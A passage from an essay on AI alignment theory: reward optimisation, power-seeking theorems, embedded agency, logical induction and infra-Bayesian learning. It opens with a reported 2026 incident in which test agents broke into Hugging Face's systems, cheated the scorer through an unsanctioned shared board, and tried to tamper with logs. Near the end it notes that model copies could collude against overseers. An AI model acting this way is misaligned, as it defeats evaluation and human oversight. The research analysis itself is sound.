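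An incident in July 2026 comes closer to reward optimisation. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the incident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had shared an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

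The days of extra work are hard to explain as corner-cutting alone, because the agents already had their shortcut and put a great deal of effort into getting credit for it. An evaluation score doesn't normally change the network, so the agents had nothing to gain from it in the sense of Turner's equation. They behaved as though earlier training had given them the aim of being marked correct.

Turner has set a stricter standard for changing his mind. He wants to see a system that, after ordinary training and without being told to maximise reward, interferes with the reward process to get reward instead of completing the task, and does this more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. One incident in one kind of test doesn't meet that standard. METR itself treats the question of motive as open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports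 that METR wants companies to log such cases and have the worst ones investigated, to find out what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them.

### Prediction or vocabulary

The simplest idea in the MDP framework is that an agent optimising a flawed score will exploit the flaw. Russell and Norvig illustrated this with a hypothetical vacuum robot long before language models existed, so the framework predicted that models would cheat before they did. That prediction was more specific than "something might go wrong", but it wasn't enough to tell how often a given model would cheat or which training methods would make cheating worse. MONA's diagrams were more informative, but only about cheating that takes several steps.

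The power-seeking theorems predicted much less. The Hugging Face agents gained access that nobody had given them, which is power in the ordinary sense. This doesn't count as a success for the theory, because nobody had written down the agents' world as a finite MDP, found the necessary symmetry, or shown that training had produced anything close to an optimal policy. The theorems would have been just as true if the agents had only worked on their exercises. Omohundro's 2008 argument gave the same reason to worry without a theorem. Turner and colleagues added a definition of power and a proof that the worry doesn't depend on giving machines human instincts.

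"Reward is not the optimization target" is easier to test, because Turner attached a forecast to it that evidence could overturn. The forecast looks less likely to hold after July 2026 than it did before, but because it can be proved wrong, it is more useful than a theorem that fits any outcome. Researchers could test the power-seeking results in a similar way by training small networks on all 24 assignments of the four rewards and counting how many learn to let the owner switch them off. For optimal agents, the count is 6. A very different number would show that the training process, rather than the count of reward functions, determines what the network does.

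Even if trained networks closely matched the ideal agents in the theorems, a Markov decision process (MDP) would leave out part of what happened in the Hugging Face incident. An MDP has a fixed set of states and actions, and the reward comes from outside the agent. The agents found actions that the test's designers had never listed, and they directed some of them at the scoring program.

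## Does the boundary between agent and environment hide the main problem?

After the Hugging Face incident, a modeller could build a larger MDP that includes the scoring program, the message board and the actions nobody had listed. Some critics think this won't help, because the problem is the boundary every such model draws between the agent and its environment. In an MDP or POMDP, the agent is outside the world, exchanges actions and signals with it, and can do as much calculation as it needs between steps, whereas a real machine is a physical part of the world it acts on.

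Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, set out this criticism at length in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and illustrate it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can alter herself. The standard theories of rational action describe Alexei, but any machine that people build will be in Emmy's position.

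### AIXI and the wet processor

The purest example of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $U$ is a general-purpose computer, and each hypothesis is a program $q$ that takes AIXI's actions and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a 20-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 30-bit one. AIXI looks ahead to step $m$ and picks the action with the highest average total reward, assuming it will pick its later actions the same way.

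Suppose AIXI controls the kitchen robot, whose processor sits next to the kettle. AIXI can consider a hypothesis in which the camera goes dark and the rewards stop once water reaches the processor. But it can't consider that the water might change how it chooses actions, because its formula assumes that every later action will also maximize expected reward. No hypothesis can include AIXI as an object in the kitchen either, because the hypotheses are all computable and AIXI isn't. AIXI can therefore predict that its rewards will stop, but it can't represent its own destruction.

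How AIXI values such a world depends on the designer's arbitrary choice of reward range. A program that stops printing before step $m$ drops out of the last sum, so AIXI assigns that future a total reward of 0. This is the worst possible total if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. The subtraction would not change the choices of an agent that was certain to reach step $m$.

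### Putting the hardware in the state

An obvious repair is to use a POMDP and make the robot's processor part of the state. Once the processor is broken, actions have no effect and the reward is 0. Suppose that serving drinks safely earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10 in total at $\gamma=0.9$. A shortcut with boiling water earns 1.5 this once, but has a 10% chance of ruining the processor. If the robot plays safe afterwards, the shortcut is worth

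$$1.5+0.9\times(0.9\times10)=9.6,$$

so the robot avoids it. A robot whose model left out the processor would value it at $1.5+0.9\times10=10.5$ and take it.

A POMDP can therefore represent an agent's death. The modeller can also include the robot's program in the state, so that rewriting the program is an action like any other. This answers the simplest version of the criticism, but Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four overlapping problems, and these modelling choices leave a large part of each unsolved.

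**Decision theory** is the problem of what it means to choose when your choice is just another fact about the world. In the main example, an agent wants money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program, which looks for a proof that taking the five pays more. If the program finds a proof, the agent takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If $P$ were provable, the agent would eventually find the proof and take the five. It would get 5, so the first half of $P$ would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, an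 agent that can prove this can also prove $P$. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show how little anyone understands about reasoning over actions an agent won't take. They don't expect real machines to behave as it describes. A POMDP avoids the puzzle because the modeller supplies $T(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the result of every action, including those the agent never takes. Emmy would have to work out those results for herself.

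Copies of the agent cause similar trouble. Suppose the robot and an exact copy each decide whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. If the model treats the copy as a part of the environment that cooperates with a fixed probability $q$, then defecting is worth $1+3q$ and cooperating is worth only $3q$. So the robot defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. The modeller could instead specify that the copy does whatever the robot does, which makes cooperating worth 3 and defecting 1. Both models are valid POMDPs, and the formalism doesn't determine which is right.

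**Embedded world-models** are models of the world that fit inside an agent smaller than the world. Suppose the robot has 10 bits of memory, which has 1,024 possible configurations. If the memory is part of the state, a full belief needs a probability for each configuration, and 10 bits can't hold them all. Adding memory widens the gap, because each new bit doubles the number of configurations.

The robot therefore has to leave out some possibilities, and one of those may be the truth. Suppose the owner tosses a fair coin every morning to choose between coffee and tea, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, that he has coffee 60% of the time or 40%. Whenever coffee is six mornings ahead, the robot is 92% sure of the first, and whenever tea is six ahead, it is 92% sure of the second. The robot will keep switching between the two for as long as he tosses the coin. Bayesian learning still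 guarantees that its predictions will be almost as good as those of its better hypothesis. But its beliefs may never settle, and the known proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

A defender can point out that engineers use approximations. AssistanceZero's network helps people build without storing a probability for every possible house. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can run it. But they object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than its world, so we may still learn little from a good approximation to AIXI about how an agent smaller than its world should think.

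**Robust delegation** concerns an agent that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) points out that people who build an AI system and a machine that improves itself are both in this position. The tools borrowed from reinforcement learning and game theory work best on this problem. Once the reward function is part of the state, as in the diagrams of reward tampering, an analyst can work out whether the agent gains by changing that function.

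But to choose a successor in a POMDP, the agent has to compare what each candidate would do in every situation, and an agent that could do this would hardly need a successor. People visiting a new city plan the route in advance and trust their later selves with the individual steps, without making that comparison. No general theory explains when a formal agent may trust its later self in this way. If it trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning, it runs into Löb's theorem again. An agent that trusts its future self without a reason may put off a task forever because it can always do the task later.

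Demski and Garrabrant also ask the reader to imagine being the clever assistant in an assistance game where the human is a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, and the assistant can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions. The assistance game avoids these problems by assuming that $\theta$ exists.

**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. A designer who searches through many programs for one that performs well may find a program that itself searches, but for something slightly different. A POMDP describes which actions a policy takes, but not how the policy works inside. It can represent a policy that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, but it doesn't indicate how likely training is to produce one.

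Testing may not reveal it either. Suppose a buyer wants a program that only ever prints 1, and can run programs but can't read them. Some programs of length $L$ print 1 for a long time and then print 0. To be certain about a program, the buyer would have to wait past the latest of these failures, and this wait grows faster with $L$ than any computable function. So in principle, no fixed amount of good behaviour proves a program safe. This is a worst case, and interpretability researchers hope to make programs readable.

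The boundary does hide a real problem. A POMDP assumes that someone has already worked out the consequences of every action and has the resources to compare them. This is not quite the problem the slogan suggests, since a POMDP can describe a robot that gets wet, rewrites itself or meets its copy.

*Embedded Agency* doesn't try to establish that this is the *main* problem. Demski and Garrabrant present their questions as an intellectual puzzle and decline to connect each one to a particular way that AI could fail. They think developers who build powerful systems with confused basic concepts will be in a bad position. That is reasonable, but it isn't enough to support the first premise of the streetlight objection, that certain problems will decide whether advanced AI is safe.

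### One model, two uses

An assistance game has a second boundary between agent and environment, drawn around the person. Alex Flint raised this issue in *Our take on CHAI's research agenda in under 1500 words*, after attending the annual workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley. Flint suspected that the group's research depended heavily on treating people as agents with goals, and asked what it would mean to help a rainforest. Rohin Shah, then a member of the group, replied.

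Shah said that every model is wrong somewhere, and that he wanted to know exactly how a particular error would make the machine misbehave before he worried about it. But he agreed that a strict agent assumption looks bad, mostly because people's preferences change. A robot could learn that Alice liked sweet things in one decade and healthy things in the next, but that rule may not help it predict what she will like in the decade after.

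Flint answered that researchers use the agent model to think about the machine and also build it into the machine as its model of a human. Researchers can revise their own theory if it is mistaken, but a mistake built into the algorithm will stay there unless somebody designs the machine to revise its model of a human.

I think this is the most practical point anyone has drawn from the boundary. Carey's faulty robot failed in the same way, because nothing it learned could affect the broken part. Shah granted that a machine that literally played the optimal strategy of an assistance game would deserve the criticism, because the game's reward function never changes. But he didn't see why the criticism should apply to intelligent systems in general. He expected such a system to be competent enough to help people, and thought the difficulty was making it want to.

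Flint thought it was fairly easy to help a tree, by watering it and cutting away dead branches, without assuming it has goals. Shah thought this still treats the tree as trying to take in water and produce fruit, because otherwise watering it wouldn't count as help. He suggested that the group's work might extend from agents that maximise a reward to any system that steers towards some outcome, and Flint found this plausible and encouraging. Neither offered a formal version of this extension at that point.

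### What the search in the dark has found

Agent foundations should have produced results by now, and its best-known one is probably logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Soares and Critch, published in 2016. It addresses a gap in probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Under that assumption, a reasoner can't be 10% confident that a distant digit of $\pi$ is a 7, because the digit is already determined.

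Logical induction treats the reasoner as a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price serves as the reasoner's probability. The reasoner meets the standard for good reasoning if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stays at 20 cents for digits too far along to calculate in time. A trader who sells one share in each of these statements collects 20 cents every time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. The trader could do this forever, so the price has to move towards 10 cents unless somebody finds a quick way to predict the digits.

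The group proved that a computer program can meet this standard, and that the prices eventually settle into consistent probabilities. This is an advance on a problem that the standard formalisms leave out. But the program is far too slow to use, and the theorem gives no useful limit on how long the program's beliefs take to become sensible. The theorem also covers only beliefs, and in 2017 Garrabrant himself described two major obstacles to basing a theory of decisions on it.

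Infra-Bayesian learning theory deals with realizability. Vanessa Kosoy, who faulted MIRI for neglecting earlier research, developed it with Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian one is a *set* of probability distributions, so it can make a claim about one thing and leave the rest open. Leaving out some technical detail, an agent with hypotheses $H_1,H_2,\ldots$ of weight $w_1,w_2,\ldots$ chooses the policy

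$$\arg\max_\pi\sum_i w_i\min_{\mu\in H_i}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U].$$

It judges each policy by the worst distribution in each set, and then averages over the sets.

Suppose the owner's wish for coffee depends on his sleep, his mood and much else that the robot can't model. The robot can still hypothesise, correctly, that the chance he wants coffee is between 60% and 90% every morning, whatever happened before. If the hypothesis is right, serving coffee every morning will give him what he wants at least 60% of the time on average. The robot can also consider the same hypothesis about tea, and a few weeks of observation will usually show which one is right.

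The truth now only has to lie inside one of the sets, which is a much weaker requirement than the agent having an exact description of it. The drawback is that the agent has to be more cautious. A hypothesis with a range of 0% to 100% would certainly be true, but it would guarantee nothing. Somebody still has to choose sets wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to be useful.

The mathematics isn't entirely new either, since economists have studied agents who plan for the worst distribution in a set since the 1980s. In 2024, Kosoy proved learning guarantees for a version of the multi-armed bandit, the same simple setting to which Chan's project had narrowed. Researchers who look for new concepts also have to start somewhere tractable. On this evidence, their search has produced better questions and some good theorems, but neither theory seems to have given engineers a method they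 use.

Soares counts Garrabrant and Kosoy among the few people who work on the hard problems, but he was still gloomy about the pace. In 2022 he guessed that, at the previous decade's rate of progress, such research would take about a century to explain minds well enough to align them. He allowed that early breakthroughs might lead to others, or that fifty people might manage what three to six had not. Three to six people working for a century would do 300 to 600 years of labour, which fifty people could do in 6 to 12 years. Research can rarely be divided so evenly, but the calculation shows how much his estimate depends on the size of the field.

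### Old tools inside the boundary

Other researchers have extended the established tools to cover embedded agents. The *grain-of-truth problem* comes from game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players of a repeated game who learn by Bayes' rule will come close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each gives some probability to what the others actually do. This condition is a form of realizability, but here it is hard even to assume consistently. If one player adds the other's strategy to her list of possibilities, her own best strategy may change. He then has to add her new strategy to his list, which may change his best strategy, and so on.

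Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to stop the regress. In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can. Their oracle answers questions about programs that can query the oracle themselves, such as whether a given program prints 1 with a probability above one half. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids a contradiction in such cases by answering at random with even odds. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

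Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used these oracles to build a set of strategies large enough to contain the best responses to itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and supplied one. Leike and Taylor took part in the correction. The new strategies also approach equilibrium when the players don't know which game they are playing.

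A computer can approximate these strategies as closely as anyone likes, but it can't determine how close it has come. So the result treats other agents as ordinary parts of the world, but it doesn't make any agent smaller than the world. Demski and Garrabrant had already listed the need for unlimited processing power among the limitations of agents based on reflective oracles.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Most of the group work at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. The paper starts from AIXI but has the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that contains the agent, so the agent's actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

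In the game against the copy, the robot can now learn how closely the copy's moves match its own, so the modeller no longer has to decide this. If the robot expects a match with probability $c$, cooperating is worth $3c$ and defecting is worth $c+4(1-c)=4-3c$, so it cooperates when $c$ is above two thirds. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for such agents and prove that agents whose hypotheses include the truth will approach one of them. They also prove that a preference for simple universes favours hypotheses in which the agents are similar, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

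The mathematics can also represent a history that ends. If a history has probability 0.5 and its continuations have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the history stops there. Meulemans and colleagues allow for this because programs can halt or get stuck, but one could also interpret the stop as the agent's death.

Some of Emmy's difficulties remain. The agent weighs its actions as evidence, a way of making decisions that many philosophers reject. Conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has a probability of zero, so an agent that became certain it would never take the ten-dollar bill couldn't assign that option a value. The ideal version considers every computable universe, so it is as oversized as AIXI.

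The work may still matter in practice, because Meulemans and colleagues point out that current AI agents are built on models that predict both what they will see and what they will do. Many copies of one model now run side by side, so the game against a copy is a practical concern. The reasoning that leads copies to cooperate could also help them collude against an overseer who relies on one copy to check another.

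### Is anyone confused?

These results bear on a dispute within agent foundations. *We are confused about agency*, a 2026 post by a researcher in the field, takes its title from a phrase that people around MIRI often use to argue for delaying AI until the mathematics is ready. The writer is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word. In the writer's view, statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already contain most of the necessary concepts, but few people know enough of these fields to connect them. The writer also thinks agency resembles biological life, with some shared principles and many different mechanisms, and that we shouldn't expect one elegant theory of agents with limited resources. The post does admit narrower confusions, especially about how a machine could reliably accept correction and how people could read what it has learned.

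One commenter replied that physicists before Einstein could have said the same about space and time. Their equations worked, but anomalies still pointed to a better theory. The writer answered that AI safety is more like landing on the moon, where engineers have a definite goal and overcome particular obstacles. Another participant accepted the comparison but thought the field had only reached the rocket equation. A third compared it to biology before Darwin, when naturalists had excellent classifications but didn't know what they were missing. Nobody can settle by argument whether AI safety is missing a concept, because a missing concept is hard to recognise until somebody finds it.

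The writer argues, more usefully, that a complete theory of agency might not make AI safe. Even agents with a sound theoretical justification, such as approximations to AIXI, tend to become opaque as they learn. People could therefore understand agents in general and still not know what a particular agent had come to believe or whether it would let them switch it off.
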